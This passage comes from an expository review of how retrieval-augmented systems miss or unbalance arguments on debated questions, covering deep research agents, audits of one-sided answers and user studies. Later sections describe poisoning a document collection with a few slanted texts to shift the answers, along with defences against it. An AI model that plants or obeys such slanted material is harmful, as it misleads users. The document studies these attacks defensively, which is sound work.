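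An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues suggested that length alone is harmful. They hid the extra text from the model but kept the gap it left between positions, and accuracy still fell. When Liu repeated this on the code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the same text did no harm when visible. The unusual gap was therefore the more likely cause on that task. Length may still matter for reasoning. Adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the accuracy of one of Liu's models on exam questions from 59% to 36%, though ordinary neutral text lowered it by less than two points.

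Larger models also have difficulty with conflicts between documents. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length. On 38% of these questions, the version without long reasoning failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and on 28% it did not cite the most relevant one.

In a debate, the generator can report opposing passages without choosing between them. But it may treat an objection as an error to resolve and write only the position that seems better supported. An instruction to report disagreements may help, but it can't restore the missing reply from the essay on bottled water.

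### Do long contexts make selection unnecessary?

The simplest way to avoid selection failures is to give the model everything. Recent models can process very long inputs with little loss on some tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test that added thousands of irrelevant puzzles to the context. As the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

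A context of that size could make much of the selection unnecessary for a single question. Chen and Choi's collection of Google results has about 4,500 passages per question, or roughly 600,000 tokens at 100 words per passage. A smaller option is to pass on a few hundred passages. On the web snapshot, the top 100 results from each of Chen and Choi's retrievers, pooled, usually contained every listed perspective. They come to at most 300 different passages, or about 40,000 tokens.

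Large collections, such as the full web snapshot of about 90 billion words, still require a search. The puzzle test measured whether irrelevant text distracts a model, not whether the model can collect arguments from hundreds of relevant passages. Bennani and Moslonka's small generator already did worse with more search results. Its answers were 4% to 5% less similar to the reference answers at 10,000 tokens than at shorter lengths.

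Long research tasks are harder still. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four large open models that search repeatedly and keep earlier results in the context. The models often gave up or offered uncertain, wrong answers long before the context was full. They did so more often as records of failed searches accumulated, and telling them to continue had little effect.

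A longer context also leaves the final selection to the generator. In the ten-passage example, passing on the whole collection guarantees that the generator receives C3, the objection about families without safe tap water. However, an answer of three to five sentences has little room for six arguments, so the generator has to choose among them. A developer can inspect a list of five passages before the generator uses it, but if the generator leaves out C3, the developer can find out only by checking the finished answer.

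## Do extra queries and repeated searches find the missing arguments?

Passing more text to the language model helps only with passages that a search has already found. To find others, a system can search again with different queries. In the simplest method, a language model rewords the question several times, and the system searches with each version and merges the results. In another, the model proposes viewpoints and writes a query for each. This improved coverage in six of Chen and Choi's eight tests. A research agent searches, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. Companies sell such agents as "deep research" products, which produce a long report.

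Rewording the query changes the results least. "Should bottled water be banned?" and "Is a ban on bottled water justified?" will probably find much the same passages. Finding C3, the argument about families without safe tap water, requires a query on a different subject, such as "households that cannot drink their tap water".

### How a research agent looks for gaps

Wonnink (2026), in *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, describes an agent called HERO, which works in five steps:

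1. A language model writes several times as many candidate queries as the system will use.
2. The system picks a varied subset of them.
3. For each chosen query, a separate process searches the collection, extracts relevant excerpts and merges them into a summary.
4. A model reads the summary and, if it finds a gap, writes up to two follow-up queries. It adds what they find to the summary.
5. After up to three rounds of three queries each, another model writes the report from all the summaries.

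To pick the queries, HERO uses a facility-location function, the kind that *Covering the Unseen* applied to passages. For a set Q of chosen queries, the function is

f(Q) = the sum, over all candidates j, of the larger of α × sim(question, j) and the highest sim(i, j) for any query i in Q

Here sim is cosine similarity, and α is 0.6. The function gives partial credit for candidates close to the user's question even if the system doesn't choose them, so it favours queries that cover material the question doesn't.

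Suppose the candidates are "plastic waste that a ban would prevent" (A), "landfill space taken up by water bottles" (B) and "households without safe tap water" (C), with similarities to the question of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5. A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and C has a similarity of 0.4 to both. Choosing A alone gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3. Adding B would raise it to 2.4 and adding C would raise it to 2.9, so the system picks A and C, provided the model has written C in the first place.

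Wonnink tested HERO on 100 questions from DeepResearchGym, a benchmark whose key points come from pages that people clicked when searching for the same questions. HERO's reports contained 67.6% of the key points, compared with 64.7% for the best earlier system. HERO used newer language models than the earlier systems, which may explain the lead.

In a smaller test on 20 questions, Wonnink switched off parts of the system. With a single round of four queries, the complete system covered 66.0% of the key points, compared with 62.4% without follow-up queries and 60.7% with queries picked at random from the candidates. Both differences could easily be due to chance, because scores varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of 17 to 21 points. The single round also did about as well as three rounds had in the main test, so later rounds may add little, though this comparison is rough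 because the two tests used different sets of questions.

Further searching can also go deeper into one line of inquiry without covering others. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research questions, measures breadth (how many of the main directions a report covers) separately from depth (how far it follows a chain of related points). Perplexity's deep research product scored higher on depth than the company's Sonar Reasoning Pro but slightly lower on breadth. Finding more material also doesn't guarantee a more complete report. In Samuel, Martin and colleagues' tests, the coverage of the search results predicted the coverage of the answer less well when a pipeline searched repeatedly than when it searched once.

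### Ten answers instead of one

*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) presents a system that records the viewpoints it has covered. It begins with an ordinary search and answer, then lists the viewpoints in that answer. In each later round, a language model uses the question and the list to name a missing viewpoint and write a query for it. The system searches the web and ranks the results by relevance, penalizing text that resembles passages from earlier rounds or passages already chosen in the current one. The model then writes an answer from the new viewpoint and revises it so that it still addresses the original question.

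The process ends when there are ten answers. The user therefore gets ten separate answers, not one answer that weighs ten viewpoints.

To measure variety, Hu and colleagues had a language model split the ten answers into single claims and calculated

coverage diversity = number of distinct claims / number of all claims

Two claims count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below a threshold. Another model rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows results with the closed model GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 100 questions about political and social issues.

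| Method | Distinct claims, GPT-5.1 | Quality, GPT-5.1 | Distinct claims, GPT-OSS | Quality, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs without search | 43% | 4.92 | 48% | 4.52 |
| Ordinary RAG | 40% | 4.75 | 34% | 4.35 |
| RAG with several reworded queries | 40% | 4.82 | 33% | 4.32 |
| One prompt for ten varied answers, without search | 77% | 4.80 | 87% | 4.05 |
| DIVERGE | 75% | 4.85 | 86% | 4.50 |

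DIVERGE produced about twice the share of distinct claims that ordinary RAG did, with no loss of quality, while rewording the queries made almost no difference to that share. But the share measures how much the answers differ from one another, not how complete they are. If each of the ten answers gave all six arguments about bottled water, only 6 of the 60 claims would be distinct, a score of 10%. Ten answers that each made a single, different argument would score 100%. Reworded queries may therefore have made individual answers fuller without raising the score.

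The measure may also count two opposed claims as one, since their embeddings can be nearly identical.

It is also unclear how much the searches contributed to the variety. With GPT-5.1, a single prompt asking for ten varied answers produced as many distinct claims as DIVERGE, at nearly the same quality. On average across two other GPT-5 models, such a prompt took 38 seconds and cost about 1 cent per question, while DIVERGE took 31 minutes and cost 17.5 cents. The searches were more useful with GPT-OSS-120B, whose quality rating fell to 4.05 when it wrote ten varied answers without them. With both models, the variety seems to come mainly from the viewpoints the model proposes, and the search supplies evidence for them.

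A new viewpoint can also take an answer off topic. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of DIVERGE's low-quality answers and found that 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and 17% gave too much space to side issues.

### A system can search only for viewpoints that its model proposes

Let a be the chance that the model proposes the right viewpoint, and p the chance that a single query for that viewpoint finds the argument. If n such queries succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding the argument is

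a × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the chance is 30% with one query, 53% with three and 60% with nine. Further queries can't raise it above a.

An agent that reads its results has an advantage over a fixed list of queries because it can pick up viewpoints from the documents, which raises *a* in the formula. For example, an article on plastic waste might mention in passing that some towns have lead pipes, and the agent could then search for those towns.

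But an agent that misreads the question does not reliably correct itself as it reads. Wonnink's agent took the question "what role did indians play in the wars for empire?" to be about people from India and investigated their part in the British Empire. The benchmark's key points were about Native Americans, and the agent's report contained only 20% of those points.

People who search by chat have a similar difficulty. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) ran an experiment with listings of live events, comparing a chat interface with conventional filters and with a combination of the two. People who had only the chat based their queries on what they thought the listings contained, so they found only the kinds of events they already had in mind. Filters showed people what was available. A list of the topics in a collection might help a model in the same way, though the experiment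 did not test this.

The system also has to decide when to stop. DIVERGE stops at a preset number of answers, even if viewpoints remain. HERO stops reading results for a query after a second batch in which fewer than 10% of the documents provide new citations. This rule counts citations instead of arguments, so new pages that all repeat the landfill argument can keep the search going. Once the search for that query stops, its results don't show whether another query would have found C3. Wonnink notes that OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems decide as they go whether to continue, which lets them adapt to the question but risks stopping too early.

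Research agents may also have been trained for the wrong goal. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) argues that agents that excel at finding a single correct answer may do poorly at collecting varied evidence. It calls for benchmarks and training that reward opposing viewpoints and a range of perspectives.

Users may not notice what is missing, either. Before building HERO, Wonnink analysed 35 faults that four users in chemistry research had reported in an earlier agent's work. At most nine involved relevant information that the agent had missed or dropped, while 23 involved irrelevant material. But only two users knew the subject well enough to identify omissions, so the true share of omissions was probably higher.

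### How often do research products give only one side?

The DeepTRACE audit, completed by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues on August 27, 2025, tested nine public systems on 168 debate questions and 135 questions on specialist subjects. The table leaves out three ordinary AI search engines and shows the other six systems, five of which were research modes. To pass, an answer needs at least one statement on each side of the debate. The last three columns are averages over all the audit's questions.

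| System | One-sided answers | Sources listed | Statements per answer | Statements that address the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 18.3 | 141.6 | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 57.2 | 52.7 | 45.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 7.7 | 30.1 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 13.5 | 34.9 | 41.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 33.2 | 23.9 | 12.4% |
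| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 3.6 | 36.7 | 13.2% |

Every rate is above the 40% that the audit treats as a problem. YouChat and Gemini listed many sources but still often gave one-sided answers. A listed source may not have contributed to the answer, though, and YouChat did not cite two thirds of the sources it listed. Copilot, which had the highest rate of one-sided answers, listed fewer than four sources.

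Research modes did not always do better than ordinary search. They gave one-sided answers less often for GPT-5 (54.7% against 69.7%) and Perplexity (63.1% against just over 83%), but more often for Microsoft. Copilot Think Deeper's rate was 94.8%, while BingChat, the company's ordinary AI search, had a lower rate than Perplexity's ordinary search. Length may explain GPT-5's improvement, because a single dissenting statement keeps an answer from counting as one-sided, and the research reports had four times as many statements. If every statement had a 1% chance of dissenting from the question's slant, about 70% of answers with 35 statements would be one-sided, but only 24% of those with 142. In fact, 54.7% of the long reports contained no dissent, so dissent was not spread evenly across them.

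The definition also inflates some of the rates because it counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided. This could matter for Gemini and Copilot, whose answers had only about three and five statements, respectively, that addressed the question. One-sided answers were also not necessarily confident, and none of Copilot's received the highest confidence rating.

The audit can't show whether the search or the writing caused the omissions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues downloaded the sources and checked which of them supported each statement in the answer. They did not check whether the sources also contained opposing arguments that the answer left out, which would have helped distinguish the two causes.

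### Does the wording of the questions explain the result?

Many of the audit's questions are worded to favor one side, which can strongly affect the answer. In the audit's own example, GPT-5 Deep Research gave mostly reasons for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mostly reasons against a ban when asked why we should not.

The report against a ban included both C2 and C3. It described a university where a ban led students to buy other drinks, and the number of plastic bottles thrown away rose by 8.5%. It also mentioned Flint, Michigan, where the water contained lead, and said bottled water may temporarily be the only safe option in such places. So the system could find these arguments when the question called for them. The audit doesn't report how it would have answered the neutral question, "Should bottled water be banned?"

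Wonnink compared a neutral question with a loaded one. Asked "should the death penalty be legal?", HERO answered "No". Its report supported all seven of the benchmark's key points against the death penalty and contradicted four of the eight in favour, though it described the case for retribution. Asked "why should the death penalty be allowed?", HERO supported 10 of 12 key points in favour and contradicted two of the four against. This happened even though the step that looks for gaps had explicit instructions to find contradictory evidence.

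The benchmark's list of key points is also slanted the same way as the question. The list for the neutral wording has eight points in favour and seven against, while the list for the loaded wording has 12 in favour and four against, probably because people who ask loaded questions click on different pages. An agent that follows the question's slant can therefore score well on coverage.

The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when no search is involved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave models health questions and fixed documents. Answers were most often correct when the wording agreed with the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed the opposite. This order held for every model and dataset, even with a single document. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that loaded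 premises and contested terms also shift the political stance of models' answers, though part of the shift may come from models answering within the question's assumptions.

The DeepTRACE rates therefore show that research agents often leave out the other side when the question leans one way, not that they are unable to find it. Whether the omission is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone preparing for a debate may want only one side, but most people who ask slanted questions apparently don't.

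Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 713 people to write a search query about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. The queries tended to lean towards what people already believed (correlation 0.34), but only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief. Others may have done so without admitting or knowing it, but the low figure suggests that people often write slanted queries when they sincerely want information.

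### Have the rates changed since 2025?

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues presented DeepTRACE at a conference in 2026, but its figures describe the products of August 2025. Later audits have measured other things:

- *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five systems on 11,000 real queries. The same query could lead to different sources, summaries and wording depending on the system, but the audit did not measure ideology.
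- *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, sometimes took a stance on debated questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Some of these answers may have presented both sides further down, so they could still pass DeepTRACE's test.
- *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, notes that earlier audits mostly examined the choice of sources, factual accuracy, citations or what users are exposed to.

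None of these audits gives a rate comparable to DeepTRACE's, so they don't show whether the share of one-sided answers has risen or fallen. A useful repeat of the audit would word each question neutrally and with a slant each way, and give the generator the same documents each time to separate the effect of the search from that of the writing. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) uses a similar design for medical questions, pairing positive and negative wordings with the same evidence.

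### Do one-sided answers affect what people search for next?

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chat system based on GPT-4. For each topic, both systems searched the same 47 documents, which were roughly balanced between the two sides.

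The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5% with the search engine and 15% to 16% with the chat system. People made only three or four queries each, so this amounts to about one extra confirming query for every two chat users and one for every 20 or so search engine users. The essays were equally slanted in all groups, and people's stated opinions hardly changed.

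The second experiment added chat systems that leaned towards or against the user's view, both in the documents they searched and in how they wrote their answers.

| Chat system | Surplus of confirming queries | Surplus of confirming sentences in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 42.9% | 51.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 34.8% |
| Disagrees with the user | 12.3% | 15.6% |

People who received answers that agreed with them went on to ask for more information supporting their view. People who received opposing answers wrote more balanced essays but hardly changed what they asked. The comparison between these two groups is more reliable than comparisons with the neutral group, because people were randomly assigned to the agreeing or disagreeing system, whereas the neutral group consisted of the chat users from the first experiment. Sharma and colleagues observed only a single short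 session with a 2023 model, and they designed the agreeing and disagreeing systems to favour one side. The results show that one-sided answers can narrow later searches, but the study did not measure how often current products have this effect.

Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On three of the four topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of the query they had been given, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. An answer that passes DeepTRACE's test can therefore still lead readers towards one side.

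Searching again did not appear to help people correct the slant of their first search either. In a small study of 130 people who wrote their own queries about caffeine, final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at least as strongly after two searches (0.73) as after one (0.58).

Broadening the answer worked better. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about age and mental ability, then gave them a chatbot's answer of about 250 words. They instructed one version of the chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. People who read the broader answers had a more positive view afterward of how mental abilities change with age. They also rated the answers as no less useful or relevant, so users may not be disappointed if a product answers a slanted question with both sides.

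## What happens when the collection leans, and do quotas per side correct it?

Further searches can only find arguments that the collection contains, and a collection may hold many more texts for one side than the other. This can happen by chance. For example, the args.me corpus comes mostly from one debate portal, so the interests of that portal's users shape the balance on most topics. The imbalance can also be deliberate, because many collections accept web pages, uploads or edits from people who may want to influence the answers.

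### How far do a few added texts move the answers?

Yang and colleagues tested this on 210 questions about 42 debated topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Their collection of 51,898 documents included about 35 texts per topic from ProCon.org, split almost equally between the two sides. They then added two, four, five or seven short texts per topic, all arguing the same side. A language model wrote these from ProCon material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 texts, and the final review found that the sources supported every verifiable claim.

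The table shows the stance score, which is the share of answers that support the proposition minus the share that oppose it. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the answers from the top five results.

| Texts added per topic | Average share of the topic's ProCon texts | Score with supporting texts added | Score with opposing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
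| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With seven supporting texts per topic, the share of supporting answers was 37 percentage points higher than the share of opposing ones. Even with two such texts per topic, the answers leaned more than they usually would by chance.

The added texts took up a larger share of the context than of the collection. At 18.9% of the collection, they filled 35% of the five places in the context when they supported the proposition and 28% when they opposed it. Their form may have helped, since dense retrievers tend to favour short, focused passages. Each added text had 45 to 82 words, while the ProCon texts had up to 361.

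Four other generators also moved in the direction of the added texts. Yang and colleagues don't report how these models answered without the additions, so a single score could partly reflect a model's own lean. Comparing each model's score with supporting texts to its score with opposing texts removes most of that problem. The gap was about 0.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.41 for Gemma 4.

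### What does a quota per side change?

Yang and colleagues' remedy leaves the added texts in the collection but changes which results reach the generator. The system uses a classifier's labels to fill a quota of two texts for, two against and one neutral from the first 20 results, or from the first 50 if necessary. It fills any places still empty with the best remaining results. The full method also adds an instruction to the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

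The next table compares this method with simpler ones, all with seven texts added per topic. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is the rule that penalises passages resembling those already chosen.

| How the system chose five texts | Score, supporting texts added | Score, opposing texts added | Added texts among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
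| Five at random from the first 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |
| Quota, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

The instruction helped little by itself, probably because a generator can't use evidence that isn't in its context. It helped more when the context contained both sides.

The quota clearly beat random choice in both directions, but clearly beat MMR only when the added texts opposed the proposition. When they supported it, the difference was 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to 0.149, so either method could be better. The quota alone also left a clear lean of +0.153 in that direction. Yang and colleagues did not test MMR with the instruction, and that combination might have done nearly as well as the full method.

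MMR selected fewer of the added texts than the quota did, but when the added texts were opposing, its answers leaned further towards opposition. Keeping out planted texts therefore does not guarantee a balanced answer, because the remaining texts can also favour one side.

With the full method, the four other generators scored between −0.034 and +0.063. The evidence is weaker when only two texts were added per topic. In that case, the full method moved the score about 0.11 closer to zero in both directions, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

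The quota may be more useful in ordinary use than as a defence. On the collection without added texts, the full method raised argument coverage by about half a point out of 5 and the relevance rating from 4.72 to 4.88. The stance score hardly changed (+0.043 against +0.033), so the ordinary answers had left out arguments without leaning to one side overall. This test doesn't separate the quota's effect from the instruction's, which alone may have prompted the generator to mention more arguments. The ordinary answers also came from an earlier run, and the researchers have no record of the exact model version it used.

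Labelling 20 texts added only 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the generator took to write an answer.

### When the labels are wrong

A quota per side depends on how accurately the texts are labelled by side. The classifier assigned the right side to 90.5% of the added texts, but choosing five texts per question gives more chances for an error. At least one of the five had the wrong label on 30.5% of questions when the added texts were supporting, and on 23.3% when they were opposing.

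One question asked whether people prefer digital voting methods. Several of the added texts defended electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, with words such as "disaster". The classifier mislabeled two of these texts as opposing voting machines, and they filled the two places for opposing texts. As a result, the generator received four supporting texts, one neutral text and no opposing text, although the first 20 results included seven opposing ones. All four supporting texts came from the added set, while the plain top five contained three added texts.

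Wrong labels did not clearly weaken the full method. With the quota alone and opposing texts added, answers leaned towards the added texts by 0.143 on questions with a wrong label and away from them by 0.094 on the rest. This was the only one of six comparisons with a difference clearly larger than chance. The two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wrong labels caused the lean.

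Labelling could be harder in other collections, because Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on ProCon texts that shared the test texts' style, though not their topics. Long web pages that discuss objections before rejecting them would probably cause more errors. The study also used only one retriever, one source of questions and texts in English. Texts written by campaigners may give different results from the uniform, machine-written ones that the study added.

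### Equal sides, missing arguments

Even with perfect labels, a quota can leave out most of the arguments. In the ten-passage example, a quota of two per side selects P1 twice and C1 twice, covering only two of the six arguments. The fifth place adds no argument, because none of the passages is neutral and Yang and colleagues' rule would fill it with the next in rank, "I agree, ban it". Their coverage ratings still rose, perhaps because ProCon.org lists arguments separately, so two texts for the same side are less likely to repeat each other there than on a debate forum.

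Repeats may also affect the reader if they remain in the answer. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that even people who accept climate science found a sceptical claim more believable after a single repetition.

The system can keep the quota and avoid repeats by taking the two best different arguments on each side. It would then choose P1 and P2 for a ban and C1 and C2 against it. If the fifth place goes to the highest-ranked passage with a new argument, the system adds P3, and the context covers all six arguments except C3, about families without safe tap water. But this rule requires software that can recognise when two passages make the same argument, which language models do unreliably.

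### Filtering out slanted texts

A system can also try to remove slanted texts before it chooses. Fact-checking is a poor way to find them, because true statements alone can slant a collection. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran an automatic fact-checker on ordinary Wikipedia passages and on one-sided passages written by a language model. Of the sentences it could check, it found support for 63% in the ordinary passages and 73% to 79% in the one-sided ones.

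Their filter, BiasDef, uses embeddings instead. It retrieves more candidates than it needs and finds the direction in which their embeddings vary most. If the candidates are all about the same question, this direction often separates supporters from opponents. Each passage's position along it is its polarization score:

score = u · e

Here e is the passage's embedding and u is the unit vector in that direction. On 50 questions, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.90 with GPT-5.2's ranking of how strongly passages supported or opposed the proposition.

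BiasDef then searches for a group of passages that are unusually similar to the question and lie towards one end of the scale. It makes some corrections for passages it may have wrongly included or missed, removes the group, and passes on the best of the remaining passages.

Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef on 452 open questions with a collection of Wikipedia pages. The table shows the results with five one-sided passages added per question. In the last column, 100% means the added passages moved the answers' scores by as much as the average answer differed from zero before the passages were added. The two figures are for passages at opposite ends of the scale.

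| How the system chose five passages | Added passages among the five | Relevant ordinary passages among the five | Same, with nothing added | Shift in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity | 92–93% | 6–7% | 64% | 125% / 203% |
| MMR | 22–23% | 26–27% | 34% | 87% / 118% |
| BiasDef | 19% | 48% | 56% | 28% / 12% |

BiasDef let in nearly as many of the added passages as MMR did, but it kept many more useful ones, and the answers shifted much less. That last result warrants caution because Wu and Saxena used the same kind of score to produce the one-sided passages, filter them and measure the answers. They did not test whether human readers would notice the difference.

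The filter could also remove honest texts. Supporters' claims tend to resemble the question more closely than opponents' do, so a group of ordinary supporting texts can look like a planted one. Even when no texts had been planted, the filter reduced the share of relevant passages from 64% to 56%. It is also less effective against slanted texts that don't fit the pattern it looks for. A quota doesn't require anyone to identify planted texts, but someone must decide how much space each side deserves.

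### What is a fair share?

*Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) lists three common targets for a fair ranking: equal shares for each group, shares that match the whole collection, and shares that match the relevant documents. In an example from *FAIR* (2021), 70% of the candidate documents about coffee describe its benefits and 30% describe its risks. A fair list could therefore be split 50 to 50 or 70 to 30.

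*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives another definition, using the question "Should zoos exist?" as an example. It calls a ranking fair if a document's viewpoint doesn't affect its position. On average, each side then appears in proportion to its share of the documents. But a short list can still leave a side out. If 10% of the documents oppose zoos and the system picks five without regard to viewpoint, it will pick no opposing document 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

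One argument for giving each side equal space is that the number of texts on a side reflects how much people have written, which may have little to do with how good their reasons are. Someone deciding how to vote on a bottled-water ban needs the best arguments on each side, and a twentieth article about landfills adds little. Equal space also limits how much a campaign can gain by adding texts for its side. In Yang and colleagues' test, adding seven texts raised one side's share of a typical topic's ProCon texts from 50% to about 58%. With proportional shares, that side's share of the answer would rise by the same amount.

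Wikipedia has faced a similar choice. Larry Sanger, one of its founders, argues that Wikipedia should not take sides. He cites his 2002 draft of its neutrality policy, under which editors were to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". Under the current policy, they should represent the significant views in reliable sources "proportionately". Sanger's rule doesn't strictly require equal space, since an article can give one side more room without endorsing it. But proportional space requires editors to judge how much weight to give each view.

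### Space in proportion to opinion

Some questions are about how opinion is divided. If 90% of small business owners dislike a tax policy and 10% like it, a summary that gives both views equal space misleads a user who asks what small business owners think. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a system should reproduce the spread of opinion in such cases. They measure how well it does this with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of "moving" needed to turn one distribution into another.

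Suppose 70% of a hotel's reviews are strongly positive, with a sentiment score of +30, and 30% are strongly negative, with a score of −30. If the search returns only positive reviews, turning its list into the true distribution means moving 30% of the reviews by 60 points:

0.3 × 60 = 18

A list with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews has a distance of 0.2 × 60 = 12. By this measure, representing both sides equally is also an error, though a smaller one than leaving out the negative reviews.

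Before any search, Agrawal and colleagues' system, O-RAG, uses a language model to split each document by subject, such as breakfast or parking, and attach notes on the sentiment, its strength and the kind of author. It then searches these pieces with ordinary methods. O-RAG doesn't reserve places in the results for any opinion, and its designers expect the notes to make a representative mix easier to find.

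A test compared O-RAG with an ordinary index of the same texts, using 48 questions about forums for online sellers and 57 about reviews of three hotels. With O-RAG, the distance to the collection's spread of sentiment was 18% smaller for the forums and 24% to 48% smaller for the hotels. Five people compared the two systems' answers to the forum questions without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred O-RAG's in 79.2% of 48 pairs (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%).

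Several details make these results less decisive. Agrawal and colleagues report the forum improvement as statistically significant for lists of 10, 40 and 60 documents, but not for lists of 20, where the 18% figure comes from. They also chose subjects on which opinion was mixed, where an ordinary search can miss the most views. Much of the gain came from splitting the documents by subject. With one of two language models, splitting alone produced a wider range of sentiment than the full system (a standard deviation of 13.1 against 11.56).

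The search results also covered 13% fewer of the sellers' revenue bands and 7% fewer of the categories for length of experience. But coverage of both improved among documents that mentioned the subject of the question, which means that much of the ordinary index's apparent variety had come from documents about something else.

O-RAG is unproven on debates about a proposition, because sentiment about a hotel differs from a side in an argument. It also treats the collection as a sample of public opinion. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, and it fails when somebody has added texts to one side. They answer the objection that their approach could amplify fringe views by saying that it gives each view only the space its frequency warrants. This limits the space a rare falsehood gets, but a popular falsehood would still get a large share.

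### The objection from false balance

Equal space can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side. Critics of journalism call this false balance, and their standard example is coverage that pairs a climate scientist with someone who denies that people are warming the planet. A quota can produce the same effect. If 4% of the texts on a question dissent and the search ranks them no better or worse than the rest, the first 50 results will contain about two of them. Under the rule of two per side, the system would search down to about rank 50 to find them and give 40% of the context to a view found in 4% of the texts. Yang and colleagues designed their quota for questions without a widely accepted answer, but the quota includes no test for whether a question is of that kind.

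Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how such pairs affect readers. In one experiment, 393 people each saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. For instance, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. Another statement said that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs; 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read one comment from an economist on each side.

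The pair of comments made people see less agreement on the statements that most economists accepted, but made little difference on the divided ones. It also made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy. The effect was modest, but it occurred even though everyone was shown the exact percentages. The experiment measured what people thought the experts believed, and was not designed to test whether the comments changed people's own views.

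Imundo and Rapp (2022) found a similar effect for climate change in three experiments reported in *When fairness is flawed*. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of expert agreement, even when the text also included the consensus view. A statement afterwards about the weight of the evidence removed the effect. This is consistent with Koehler's result. He compared people who saw only percentages with people who saw percentages and comments, so his experiment shows that the percentages did not fully cancel the effect of the comments, though they may still have reduced it.

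These findings support a different rule, weight-of-evidence reporting, under which a journalist presents the opposing views and tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. A debate could reflect this by giving the stronger side more speakers, and a retrieval system could do so by giving it more passages. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested whether adding speakers is enough in three laboratory experiments with 887 people. Participants watched an invented television debate about vaccination against a fictitious disease, with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier.

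Watching the deniers made people less favourable to the vaccine, and Schmid and colleagues found no evidence that the five-to-one majority reduced the damage. In the third experiment, all the guests spoke, including the extra advocates. A warning about false balance before the debate did reduce the damage. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports the same benefit from explaining false balance before people read articles about climate change. Both warnings worked in experiments where the researchers knew which side the evidence supported. Schmid and colleagues also caution that their own result may hold only for highly educated people such as students.

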